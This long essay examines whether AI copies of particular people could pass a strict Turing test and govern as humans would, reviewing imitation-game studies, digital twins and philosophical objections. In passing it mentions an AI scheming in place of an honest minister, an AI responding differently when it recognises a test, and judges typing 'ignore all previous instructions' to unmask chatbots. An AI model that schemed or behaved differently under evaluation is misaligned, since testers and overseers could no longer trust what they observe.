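One commenter repeated jimrandomh's worry about deceptive AI, and Roko replied that humans deceive each other all the time. His reply fairly defends the proof, because a copy of a scheming minister schemes as often as he does and so leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. But it doesn't address an AI that schemes in place of an honest minister, which the proof excludes by assumption.

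Another commenter objected that human organisations are misaligned too. Dictatorships resist correction, corrupt officials reward themselves, and states have built pyramids and committed genocide. The commenter wrote that every attempt to design a government free of such faults has failed, and that a government of copies would not stop other people from building a dangerous self-improving AI. Roko answered that his scheme would at least achieve an outcome "equal to the outcome we would get without AI", and that he knew of no other proposal that did.

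His first definition doesn't guarantee that, because it compares the copies with the current system of human government, and people within that system are building AI. Faithful copies of today's politicians and engineers would be as likely as the originals to build a dangerous superintelligence. The post does say we should probably avoid building a strongly superhuman "black box", but leaves how to enforce this to later posts.

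The last objection was that copies might be perfect substitutes individually and still behave unexpectedly as a group, just as a pile of sand can seem stable while someone adds grains and then collapse. Roko replied that a thousand piles from the same well-mixed batch all vary within one distribution, and that piles of copies would belong to it too. He is right about exact copies, because if replacing everyone changed the outcome, some single replacement along the way must have changed it.

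For approximate copies, that single change may be too small to notice. Suppose 100 million people vote in a two-candidate election, each equally likely to choose either candidate. Each voter's copy votes for the first candidate with a probability of 50.01 per cent. Telling one copy from its original with 95 per cent accuracy would take about 270 million of its votes. Yet if copies replaced all the voters, the first candidate's chance of winning would rise from 50 per cent to about 98 per cent, because the bias adds 10,000 votes on average and chance typically shifts the count by only about 5,000. If the copies' errors went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, but copies from the same training process might well share a bias.

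### The copies in the proof and the AI on the desk

If sufficiently exact copies exist, the argument shows that some collection of machines would govern as people do, so being made of machines does not in itself prevent a system from being friendly in Roko's first sense. The result for his second sense is less practical, because the best team for a given U may include people who have never lived, and nobody knows who they are or could study them to copy them.

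One commenter in the thread restated the post as an implication that is easier to assess. The commenter claimed that if someone can make a machine that constructs imitations of humans, technical alignment becomes mostly trivial, leaving only ordinary human politics and the problem of preventing anyone else from building a superintelligent black box. A reply called both of these problems hard, and constructing the imitators hard as well.

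The proof doesn't help us decide whether a particular AI is one of the copies, because it assumes from the start that the copies are accurate. It does imply that if a government of copies produced outcomes that human government would not have, at least one copy was not accurate enough. But the copies would already be in power by then, and the inaccuracy would be discovered as late as it was for jimrandomh's bank.

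## Whether passing belongs to the system or to its judge

Total variation distance compares a system with its target, but a real Turing test only collects verdicts, which depend on the judge as well as the machine. A sceptic may therefore say that passing is like being funny, and that the result describes the judge at least as much as the machine. If so, Roko's comparison with a centre of mass looks poor, because whether a building balances does not depend on who is looking at it.

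### The average interrogator

Turing gave this sceptic some support. In a 1948 report he called intelligence an "emotional concept". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he held that whether a machine thinks depends as much on us as on the machine. The 1948 report also describes an early imitation game restricted to chess, in which someone plays against both a person and a chess program and may find it hard to tell them apart.

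In *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot concludes that Turing treated intelligence as a response-dependent property, one defined by how observers respond. Colour is the usual example. On one common account, a tomato is red because it looks red to normal people in daylight. On Proudfoot's reading, a machine thinks if people playing the imitation game react to it as a thinking thing. Other readers take Turing to mean that thinking is just behaving as if one thinks, or that success in the game is evidence about what goes on inside the machine.

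Proudfoot writes about thinking, but her reading fits passing for a human at least as well, since being fooled is a response. A response-dependent property need not change with every observer, though. A tomato stays red when a colour-blind person looks at it, because the definition of red specifies normal observers. Turing's forecast likewise specified an "average interrogator".

According to *Normality and the Turing Test*, this interrogator is a mathematical abstraction made from the verdicts of many judges. The method comes from astronomers, who averaged repeated measurements of a star's position because the errors tend to cancel out. In the nineteenth century, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied it to people, treating individual differences as errors around a true mean. One judge may take every shy person for a machine and another may trust anyone who makes a joke, but such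 quirks should matter little over enough games.

Averaging removes the effect of individual whim. If judges pick the machine half the time, chance typically shifts the observed rate by 5 percentage points over 100 independent games and by half a point over 10,000. But the rate settles on the mean of the population the judges came from. Astronomers can average their measurements because they are all looking at the same star. Two populations of judges may have different means, and recruiting more judges from one doesn't reveal the other's. *Normality and the Turing Test* largely concedes this. It accepts that the human type a test picks out belongs to a particular society and period, that judges and participants must share roughly the same idea of what is normal, and that nobody can guarantee that they do in an open-ended conversation.

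### Two groups of judges

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Participants spent half their games as judges and half as the human players.

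The AI players were two OpenAI models (GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o), Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All the language models received basic instructions, which told them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and which added some background information. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the judge took it for the human:

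| System | Prolific judges (games) | Undergraduate judges (games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% (147) | 69.2% (107) |
| LLaMa with persona | 64.7% (139) | 45.4% (108) |
| LLaMa without persona | 47.1% (70) | 26.4% (53) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% (76) | 27.7% (65) |
| ELIZA | 27.4% (73) | 18.3% (60) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% (71) | 16.7% (54) |

Judges who guess at random also produce a win rate of 50 per cent, so that figure means little unless the same judges can spot a poor imitator. The study included ELIZA to check this, and the judges spotted it in 77 per cent of games.

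With both groups combined, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona and 36 per cent without it. The difference comes from the system rather than the judges, because a system includes its instructions. GPT-4.5 with the persona and GPT-4.5 without it are therefore two systems, and the first imitates people better. The question "Does GPT-4.5 pass?" is incomplete without the instructions, much as a benchmark score is incomplete without the test set-up.

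The difference between the columns is a bigger problem for the statistical reply. All six systems did better with Prolific judges, by 6 to 21 percentage points. LLaMa with the persona won most of its games with Prolific judges and fewer than half with the other group. If judges alone caused that gap, LLaMa would score above 50 per cent with any mixed panel in which more than about a quarter of the judges were Prolific workers, so whoever recruited the panel could decide the result.

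The judges may not be the only cause, however. Undergraduates compared the AI with other undergraduates, and Prolific workers compared it with other Prolific workers, so the human comparison changed along with the judges. The instructions also differed slightly between the studies. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. The study can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a win rate measured over hundreds of games with one group may not hold for another.

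Within each group, neither age nor knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who judged well. The judges' questions may have mattered more. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games, but their verdicts were most accurate in the few games where they typed something bizarre or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tricks worked or whether good judges happened to use them.

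Jones and Bergen also ran a version in which every game lasted 15 minutes, with 205 people from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of 150 games and LLaMa won 56 per cent of 151, while ELIZA won 17 per cent of 95. Extra time alone evidently didn't help the judges much. Jones and Bergen leave tests with judges who are experts, have practice, or have money at stake to later work.

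### Winning too often

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games. Reversing their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine in those games, so the system was distinguishable from the human players even though it usually fooled the judges.

Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a player matches the judge's idea of a human, or clashes with the judge's idea of an AI. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. People also vary in how human they seem, so one person might beat most others, as GPT-4.5 did.

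This is a fair defence if the question is whether the system falls within the range of human behaviour, but Roko's target is one person. A judge who has to choose between Ana and an exact copy of her, with the same instructions, will pick the copy half the time, even if the judge thinks all humans are rude. The judge's expectations can affect the win rate only if the two players differ.

In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) disputes what should count as a pass. He distinguishes an absolute criterion, which defines perfect performance, from a relative one, which measures how near a machine comes to it. With three players, perfect performance means a win rate of 50 per cent. With two players, where the judge talks to one partner, either a person or a machine, it means that judges call the machine human as often as they call people human. If they call the machine human 50 per cent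 of the time and people 75 per cent, the machine has reached two-thirds of the ideal.

This comparison deals with a problem that Turing raised in 1952 about the two-player version, that judges afraid of looking foolish might call every player a machine "without proper consideration". The comparison would expose such judges, because they would fail every person as well as every machine. Giunti's ratio works less well above 1. GPT-4.5 with the persona would score 1.46, which sounds better than a perfect copy but means that the system is recognisably different from a person.

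Giunti's main target is an experiment by Restrepo Echavarría, whose judges identified ChatGPT-4 correctly in 9 of 10 games. Restrepo Echavarría considered it safe to conclude that the model fails, because someone guessing would get exactly nine right less than 1 per cent of the time. Giunti points out that a proper test must also count the other results that are at least as unlikely, which raises the probability to 2.1 per cent. This is low enough to reject a perfect pass at the common 5 per cent threshold, but not at 1 per cent. Even at the 5 per cent threshold, the result is compatible with both a machine that never fools anyone and one that fools judges 44 per cent of the time. Giunti also objects that all ten games used a single set of instructions, so they can't show what the model would do with others.

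Small samples have also led to premature claims of a pass. Some people credited the chatbot Eugene Goostman with passing in 2014, when it fooled judges in 10 of 30 conversations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions that PC Therapist fooled half the judges in 1991, and argues that none of these trials was large enough to show how an average interrogator would do. It also treats the success rate, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings of the test.

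### Language models as judges

Mitropolsky and colleagues replaced the human judges with language models, which makes it easier to change the judge while keeping the rest of the game the same. In their main experiment, each of nine models judged whether its partner was another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. The models played 2,160 games, with 40 for each pairing among the three leading models and 25 for every other pairing.

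Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised itself in 39 of 40 games and spotted Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it in 22 of 40. The second result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 69 per cent. When Mitropolsky and colleagues fixed the number of questions in advance, Claude spotted Gemini's imitation 40 per cent of the time with one turn and 90 per cent with three or more. Gemini's success at spotting Claude's imitation rose from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent.

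These rates are all multiples of 10 per cent, and an error estimate in the study uses ten games, so each rate probably comes from ten games. If Claude's true rate were the same in both settings, chance would produce a gap as large as 4 out of 10 against 9 out of 10 about 6 per cent of the time. But the rate stayed at 90 per cent when the number of turns increased further, so more questions probably did help.

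Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, was a weak judge. It accepted Gemini's imitation of Ministral in nearly every game, however many turns it had. It failed to notice real differences between the two, and repeating the test with it would only confirm this.

Another set of games kept the imitators but changed the judge, which now had to recognise a named model other than itself. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted between 83 and 96 per cent of imitations, depending on the imitator, while Gemini accepted between 0 and 3 per cent. Claude accepted 66 per cent of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 23 per cent of those by Qwen3 32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Each percentage comes from about 30 games, ten for each of three models imitated. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that Gemini, like Turing's nervous jurors of 1952, was biased towards answering "imitation". Despite its low acceptance rates,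 it separated good imitators from bad ones less well than Claude did.

The result also depended on the judge's instructions. In further games, Mitropolsky and colleagues told Claude to ignore style and identity and to set its partner at least one real task, such as a mathematics or coding problem. Claude then spotted Gemini's imitation in only 1 of 25 games. When the researchers also told Claude to ask the hardest questions whose answers it could check, it spotted the imitation in 5 of 25. Claude had apparently relied on Gemini's manner in the earlier games, and Gemini did the tasks well enough to pass.

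The same imitator passes with one judge and fails with another, but this favours the sceptic less than it seems to, because the results don't count equally. Claude accepted itself in 39 of 40 games and Gemini's imitation in 18 of 40. The gap between those rates, about 0.53, is a lower limit on the total variation distance between the two sets of conversations, allowing for sampling error. That limit would still hold if another judge read the same conversations and noticed nothing.

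With the ban on style and identity, Claude accepted itself in all 25 games and the imitation in 24, which gives a lower limit of only 0.04. Gemini may still have been far from a perfect copy in those conversations, even though Claude failed to show it. However many judges are fooled, a better one might still succeed, and a single judge who succeeds reliably is enough to establish a difference for everyone.

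Mitropolsky and colleagues average each model's results as imitator and judge across the main experiment, and the resulting ranking broadly agrees with those from standard AI benchmarks. This agreement would be hard to explain if the verdicts reflected only the judges' quirks. However, the averages depend on which nine models took part.

### Relative is not the same as subjective

Suppose a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100. Her velocity is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and the question of how fast she is moving has no answer until someone says relative to what. Her velocity is relative, but it isn't subjective as her enjoyment of the journey is, because it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings or opinions.

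Turing-test results are relative in the same way. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 69 per cent of five-minute games against San Diego undergraduates when other undergraduates judged. Each verdict is a judge's personal impression, but how often such judges would form that impression is a fact that anyone can investigate. This also answers the version of the objection based on Proudfoot, because a response-dependent property can be objective once its definition specifies whose responses count and under what conditions.

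The comparison with velocity is imperfect because no rule converts a win rate among Prolific workers into one among undergraduates, whereas one velocity can be converted into the other by adding the speed of the train. Judges also change over time because people's expectations of machines change, as Jones and Bergen note, so a system that passes this year might fail with similar judges in five years even if the system itself hasn't changed.

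Roko's criterion avoids most of the sceptic's objection, though the objection is a good one against a forecast about average interrogators. The stricter version of the criterion, from his comments, involves no judge. Under the version in his post, a system fails if even one detector succeeds, however many others are fooled.

A formula without judges can still depend on an arbitrary choice. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as

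Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula rewards success in a wide range of situations and doesn't ask what anybody thinks of the agent.

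But the length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose one agent is perfect at a maze and hopeless at a card game, and another is the reverse. If the shortest program for the maze takes 10 bits and the shortest for the card game takes 20, the maze counts 1,024 times as much, and the first agent scores far higher on these two environments. On a machine with a built-in command for dealing cards, the lengths might be reversed, and the second agent would then score higher.

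Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this problem affects the whole measure. For any agent that a computer can run, one can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, can come close to the minimum if it is built for one machine and scored on another. Leike and Hutter call the measure subjective, but "relative" seems more accurate, because the ranking is the same for everyone once the machine is fixed. The formula gives no basis, however, for choosing one machine over another.

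The average distance between a system and its target has the same weakness, because it depends on how much weight each condition gets. Suppose one machine matches Ana perfectly at work and poorly at home, and another does the opposite. Which is closer to her on average depends on how much weight work and home each get. Roko's year of ordinary life partly settles the weights, because Ana's own habits determine how often each condition comes up. The worst-case distance uses no weights, and by that measure both machines fail.

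## Whether a particular person supplies a fixed standard

Measuring how far a machine is from Ana requires a set of probabilities for each. The machine's are easy to get because anyone who runs the software can draw as many answers from it as they like, but nobody can do this with Ana. Roko's criterion still assumes that she has definite probabilities, and if she has none, there is nothing for a machine to match.

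### A year that nobody lives twice

Engineers could make the many copies of the machine that Roko's detector needs, but they could not make the many copies of Ana. She lives each year only once, and nobody can restart her year from 1 January with a small change, such as making her slightly sleepier, to see what she would have done.

The same problem arises with a single question, because Ana never meets the same condition twice. If her friend asks for help again next Saturday, she will remember this Saturday. He gets one answer per condition, and from a yes he can conclude only that her probability of saying yes was above zero. To arrive at 60 per cent, he has to pool answers from different occasions. If he has asked 20 times in two years and she has agreed 12 times, he must assume that the requests were alike and that Ana hadn't changed, although she may well be less willing to help after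 carrying sofas on 12 Saturdays.

In *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI copies of personalities, Brunet (2026) accepts that this can't be avoided. He compares a person's behaviour to the weather. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but the climate, meaning how often it rains in that season, is predictable. A person's "climate" is the probability of each response given their history and the context, which is T(r | c). Nobody can observe all the lives a person might have led, so measuring their climate requires a few repetitions and a model, and Brunet wants the model's assumptions stated. He also thinks it is a mistake to fault a copy for departing from what the original did over six months, because the original would have departed from it too if they had lived those months again.

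Whether the 60 per cent is a fact about Ana depends partly on the chosen mixture of rested and sleepy copies. Suppose rested copies say yes 80 per cent of the time and sleepy copies 40 per cent. If half the copies are sleepy, her overall rate is 60 per cent. If only a quarter are, it is 70 per cent. These two versions of Ana are 0.10 apart, twice the distance between the first and the machine that says yes 55 per cent of the time. Roko asks for "run-of-the-mill" starting conditions, but that phrase does not specify the mixture. Once the mixture is fixed, there may well be a fact about how often such copies would agree, just as there may be a fact about how often a coin would land heads in a million tosses that nobody makes. The identical copies are an idealisation, and any figure her friend works out from 20 Saturdays is an estimate from a model.

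A judge can still detect a bad copy of Ana, even though there is only one Ana. A tester asks Ana and the machine the same question against the same background, shows the judge both responses in random order, and uses a new question each time. If the machine's probabilities equal Ana's under every condition, any judge will be right half the time on average, whatever those probabilities are, so a judge who does clearly better has found a difference.

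### Which function the brain computes

Roko argues from computationalism that there is something definite to match. If the brain computes a function that takes the inputs a person has received and gives the probabilities of what they do next, then that function exists whether or not anyone samples it.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a problem for the idea that someone computes one function and no other. He imagined a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. He invented an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Everything this person has done so far fits quus as well as it fits addition. If asked for 68 + 57, they will presumably say 125, but their earlier answers don't show that they were adding all along. Kripke's sceptic also argues that nothing in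 the person's mind determines whether they were adding.

Ana's past also leaves open what she would do in situations she hasn't faced. If her friend has never left £100,000 in cash on the table, ten years of her messages are equally consistent with a function under which she would steal it and one under which she never steals from him.

A computationalist can answer that Ana consists of more than her record. What she would do about the cash depends on how her brain is wired now, and a copy of the wiring would do the same. Kripke considered a similar reply, that people are adding if they are disposed to give sums. He objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that most numbers are too long for anyone to add before they die. These objections are serious for a philosopher who wants to know which rule a person means to follow, but they do little to weaken Roko's position. A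 copy of Ana should make her mistakes as often as she does, and it doesn't need to answer questions too long to ask in her lifetime.

However, the reply puts the standard inside Ana's head, so an engineer who has her messages but no scan of her brain must choose among the many functions that fit the messages.

### Unpredictable even statistically

A scan may not be possible even in principle. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether the laws of physics let an outsider scan, copy and predict a particular brain without destroying it. Ordinary chance, as in radioactive decay or the weather, would not be an obstacle, because we can give reliable probabilities for it. Aaronson is interested in a stronger kind of unpredictability, which economists call Knightian, where nobody can reliably assign probabilities to what will happen.

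Quantum physics is one possible source of it. Under the no-cloning theorem, nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If such microscopic details sometimes tipped Ana's decisions, and no outsider could assign them odds, then "60 per cent" would be the wrong sort of description of her. On Aaronson's picture, Ana may have no probabilities that anyone could ever state, whereas Kripke's problem leaves her with probabilities that an outsider can't infer from her behaviour.

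Aaronson doesn't claim that this picture is true, and remains sceptical of it. He regards the matter as an unsolved scientific question, and says that the picture would be refuted if outsiders could predict human brains as well as they can predict a digital computer with a random-number generator. A language model is such a computer. If the copies in Roko's strong form of the Turing test are too, that form comes close to contradicting Aaronson's picture, although a copy might exist without anybody being able to find it.

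A computationalist can reply with Roko's point that brains must correct most of their noise for people to think coherently. If so, quantum details rarely affect behaviour, and a copy can leave them out. Brunet adds that the no-cloning theorem doesn't apply to a classical digital description of a personality. But some noise may still affect behaviour, particularly when Ana is torn between yes and no. A computationalist will treat that noise as ordinary chance with ordinary probabilities. That seems the likelier answer, but it is a prediction about brains that neither the definition of passing nor the coherence of human thought establishes.

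Aaronson also asks whether a predictor may first replace each neuron with a microchip that does the same job, and how anyone would decide that it does. This is Roko's problem on the scale of a single cell. Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that can pass Turing's test. His doubts apply only to simulating a particular brain, which Roko's argument requires.

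### From human writing to one person's writing

Schnell raises a related statistical difficulty. He argues that human prose has no single distribution that holds in every context. A schoolchild in an exam, a mathematician proving a lemma and a novelist revising a paragraph choose words with different probabilities, so software that looks for AI text has to deal with many human distributions. He calls the probabilities in his own formulas "thought-experiment probabilities", which nobody could estimate exactly.

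Roko avoids part of this problem by choosing one person as the target. Ana still writes differently to her mother and to her landlord, but a criterion can account for this by comparing her with the machine separately under each condition.

Change over time causes more trouble. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. They gave one imitation longer and longer histories and measured how closely its wording resembled the volunteer's real replies. The resemblance grew until the history reached about eight years, then levelled off and fell slightly. They suggest that the oldest messages contain outdated habits. The fall was small and overlap in wording is a crude measure, but the difficulty is real. More data about Ana means older data, some of which no longer describes her, so the target has to be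 Ana as of a certain date.

The boundaries of the target can also be unclear. Schnell generated portions of early drafts of his essay with GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, and then rewrote most sections himself. If Ana writes her emails this way, a machine that learns from them will imitate Ana and her software together. Whoever defines the target has to decide whether that counts as passing for her.

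### Scoring a copy against the person's own consistency

People don't repeat themselves exactly, and a fair score has to allow for this. Suppose researchers put a yes-or-no question to Ana and repeat it two weeks later. If she draws both answers independently from the same distribution, with a 60 per cent chance of yes, they agree with probability

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

An exact copy of her would also agree with her first answer 52 per cent of the time. A person's consistency on retest is therefore the score a perfect copy should get. Brunet calls this score a ceiling that the person sets and better technology can't raise.

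A machine can exceed this ceiling. One that always answers yes agrees with Ana 60 per cent of the time, so it outscores an exact copy of her even though it is 0.4 away from her. A machine can also reach the ceiling without being a copy. Suppose Ana answers yes 60 per cent of the time on each of two questions. A machine that always answers yes to one, and answers yes to the other 20 per cent of the time, agrees with her 52 per cent of the time on average. It is 0.4 away from her on both questions.

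Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used this benchmark to judge simulations of real people. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, asking about their life stories and opinions. They then answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on American attitudes, and other measures, and did so again two weeks later. In a revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 had to predict each person's answers from different kinds of information, which never included the answer to the question at hand. The last column below divides each score by the retest rate:

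| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person's first answers | Share of the retest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Researchers often report a simulation's agreement as a share of the retest rate. Giving everybody the most common answer, without knowing anything about them, already scores 75 per cent on this measure. The best simulation in the table scores 92 per cent, which is about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the retest rate. An open model that Park and colleagues also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did a little better, at 75.2 per cent agreement. Park and two of his co-authors have since founded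 Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

The participants themselves changed about one answer in five within two weeks. A fixed list of Ana's answers would therefore be a poor standard, because she wouldn't meet it herself. But we can't tell from the retest why an answer changed. She may have had the same probabilities both times and drawn a different answer, or changed her mind, or misread the question. Remembering the first test may also have made her look more consistent than she is. Consistency also depends on the time between tests. On 108 of 131 questions, the participants' consistency over two weeks exceeded the reliability that earlier researchers had estimated from people interviewed two years apart.

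Other results are much less favourable. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that each receive one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, twins built from this data had reached 88 per cent of the retest rate. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of the people who had supplied the answers, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation, and put the same questions to the twins. They scored each twin's answer by how close it came to the person's own, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.833.

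Twins given over 500 of a person's answers predicted that person's responses with an average accuracy of 0.748, barely higher than the 0.746 for twins given only demographic details. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

They did help the twins' answers distinguish between people. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic versions. Peng and colleagues show how correlation can rise while the error stays the same, using two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Whether their twins answer 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, each answer is one point out, but only 3 and 5 gets the order right. Knowing that Ana is more willing to help than her neighbour is useful for social science, but a copy of Ana has to give the same answers as Ana.

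The twins' answers were also closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they simulated. Park and colleagues found the opposite when they combined interviews with survey answers. Their simulations agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent. The results may differ because Park and colleagues predicted answers to a well-known survey, partly from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues mostly asked about things their 500 questions hadn't covered. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but changing the model made little difference, and the correlation never rose above 0.232.

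### What questionnaires leave out

Park and colleagues also had their participants play games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everybody would make the average choice. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Evidently, a model can't predict what people will do with money from two hours of what they say about themselves. This is a serious gap for Roko, because his copies have to run a government, not just describe their opinions of it.

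Questionnaires with fixed answers also leave out almost everything about how a person talks. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser made an early attempt to capture this in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, and asked people to pick Dennett's answer out of five. Experts on his work were right about half the time, and guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time, so the experts could detect some difference but still often mistook the model's answers for Dennett's.

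Guo and colleagues compared judges who knew a volunteer with judges who didn't. Each judge ranked six replies to a message, one from the volunteer and five from imitations built in different ways on a small open model. The seven acquaintances put the real reply first more often than any imitation. The five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred some imitations to the real reply. A stranger with a profile can check only whether a reply suits someone of that age, education and job. The figures are rough because the study had only twelve judges and one volunteer, but the difference between the groups was large.

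Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, returned to Turing's three-player format. Their system, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, imitated Wellyanto himself. It drew on a personality test, notes on his style, a 2,400-word autobiography and 434,085 messages he had sent or received over a decade. Friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years chatted with him and the system at once for up to ten minutes, then said which was him. They were right in 13 of 20 games. In another ten games, the system competed against a friend who was also imitating him, and the judges chose the system seven times.

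Neither result differs reliably from guessing. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible both with judges who can't tell the two apart and with judges who are right four times in five. If the true rate is 65 per cent, an experiment would need about 85 games to have a good chance of showing that judges do better than guessing. The rules also made judging harder by confining judges to set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and barring questions about shared memories, which are the best way to expose an impostor. When Wellyanto and colleagues ran the game with humans only, judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 games, which is not clearly better than guessing either. People who can't reliably tell when one friend is imitating another might well fail to notice a poor copy.

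The judges' comments are more informative than their scores. They noticed too many emojis, and a "let's gooooo" early in a chat when Wellyanto usually saves it for the end. One judge called the system incompetent and got no reaction, although the real Wellyanto would have argued. The system had learned phrases he really uses but not how likely he is to use them at a given point, so it used them too often or at the wrong moment.

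All of these judges spent minutes on the task, whereas Roko's detector has a year of behaviour to work with. Brunet knows of no study in which judges dealt with a copy over weeks or months. He suspects that longer contact would expose copies that short tests miss, because a system that knows its operator can reset it may never develop the caution of a person who has to live with her mistakes. He has proposed an experiment to test this conjecture but has no data yet.

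## Comparing the criterion with centre of mass, Planck's constant and fragility

Roko compared passing for a human with a building's centre of mass and with Planck's constant. He also imagined somebody writing a book on mechanics whose readers object that the centre of mass doesn't exist until the author explains how to measure it for the particular pile of materials in front of them. His point was that the concept comes before the measurement. But a centre of mass is such a convenient quantity for engineers that the comparison can suggest more than this. It involves three separate claims:

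- The quantity has a value whether or not anyone measures it.
- Some practical procedure finds the value.
- Carrying out the procedure doesn't change what it measures.

Roko's argument requires only that a value exists. jimrandomh's objections are about whether anyone can find that value in time, and whether testing an AI affects what the testers see.

### Why a plate needs only two measurements

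The centre of mass is the average position of an object's parts, weighted by mass:

R = Σ mᵢrᵢ ÷ Σ mᵢ

where mᵢ is the mass of a part and rᵢ is its position. Suppose a building has 300 tonnes at an average height of 2 metres, 200 tonnes at 5 metres and 100 tonnes at 8 metres. The height of its centre of mass is (300 × 2 + 200 × 5 + 100 × 8) ÷ 600, or 4 metres. It was 4 metres before anyone did the sum.

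The formula requires the mass and position of every part, but the centre of mass of a flat plate can be found without it. In Rowan University's classroom demonstration *Finding the Center of Gravity*, the teacher hangs an irregular plate and a plumb line from a hole near the plate's edge, then repeats this with other holes. All the lines cross at one spot, and the plate balances on a pencil point there. Scientific American's *"X" Marks the Spot* explains that a hanging shape always comes to rest with its centre of mass directly below the point from which it hangs. The centre therefore lies on every line, so two hangings are enough to locate it.

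These two measurements predict how the plate will hang from any other point. They are enough because mechanics has a theory that links the plate's parts to the whole, in which gravity turns a rigid plate as if all its mass were at its centre of mass. No comparable theory links Ana's responses to each other. How often she agrees to move sofas and how often she lends money don't determine how often she would report a colleague for theft. A tester who has matched a machine to her under two conditions, or even two million, needs a further assumption to predict whether the two will match under the next one.

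A small hidden weight also barely moves a centre of mass. A 600-kilogram safe hidden on the top floor of the building, 8 metres up, would raise the centre by about 4 millimetres. Rare conditions likewise have little effect on the average distance between a machine and Ana, but a single one can raise the worst-case distance from 0 to 1. The comparison with a building therefore suits the criterion in Roko's post better than the stricter one he was defending when he made it.

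Hanging a rigid plate to find its centre of mass doesn't move the centre of mass. Other physical measurements do disturb what they measure, but physicists can often correct for this. Suppose someone puts a thermometer at 20°C into 50 grams of water at 80°C, and the thermometer takes as much heat to warm up as 5 grams of water would. Both end up at about 74.5°C, and anyone who knows the other figures can calculate the original 80°C, because the disturbance follows a known law. An AI that recognises a test may respond to it in any number of ways, and testers know of no law that would let them calculate from its response how it behaves elsewhere.

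### A constant that belongs to no particular system

Planck's constant is a worse comparison. It relates the energy of a particle of light to the light's frequency, and IUPAC's *Planck constant*, an entry in a reference work for chemists, calls it a fundamental constant of nature. Roko's criterion has to distinguish the AIs that pass from those that don't, but Planck's constant is the same everywhere, so it doesn't distinguish one building or person from another.

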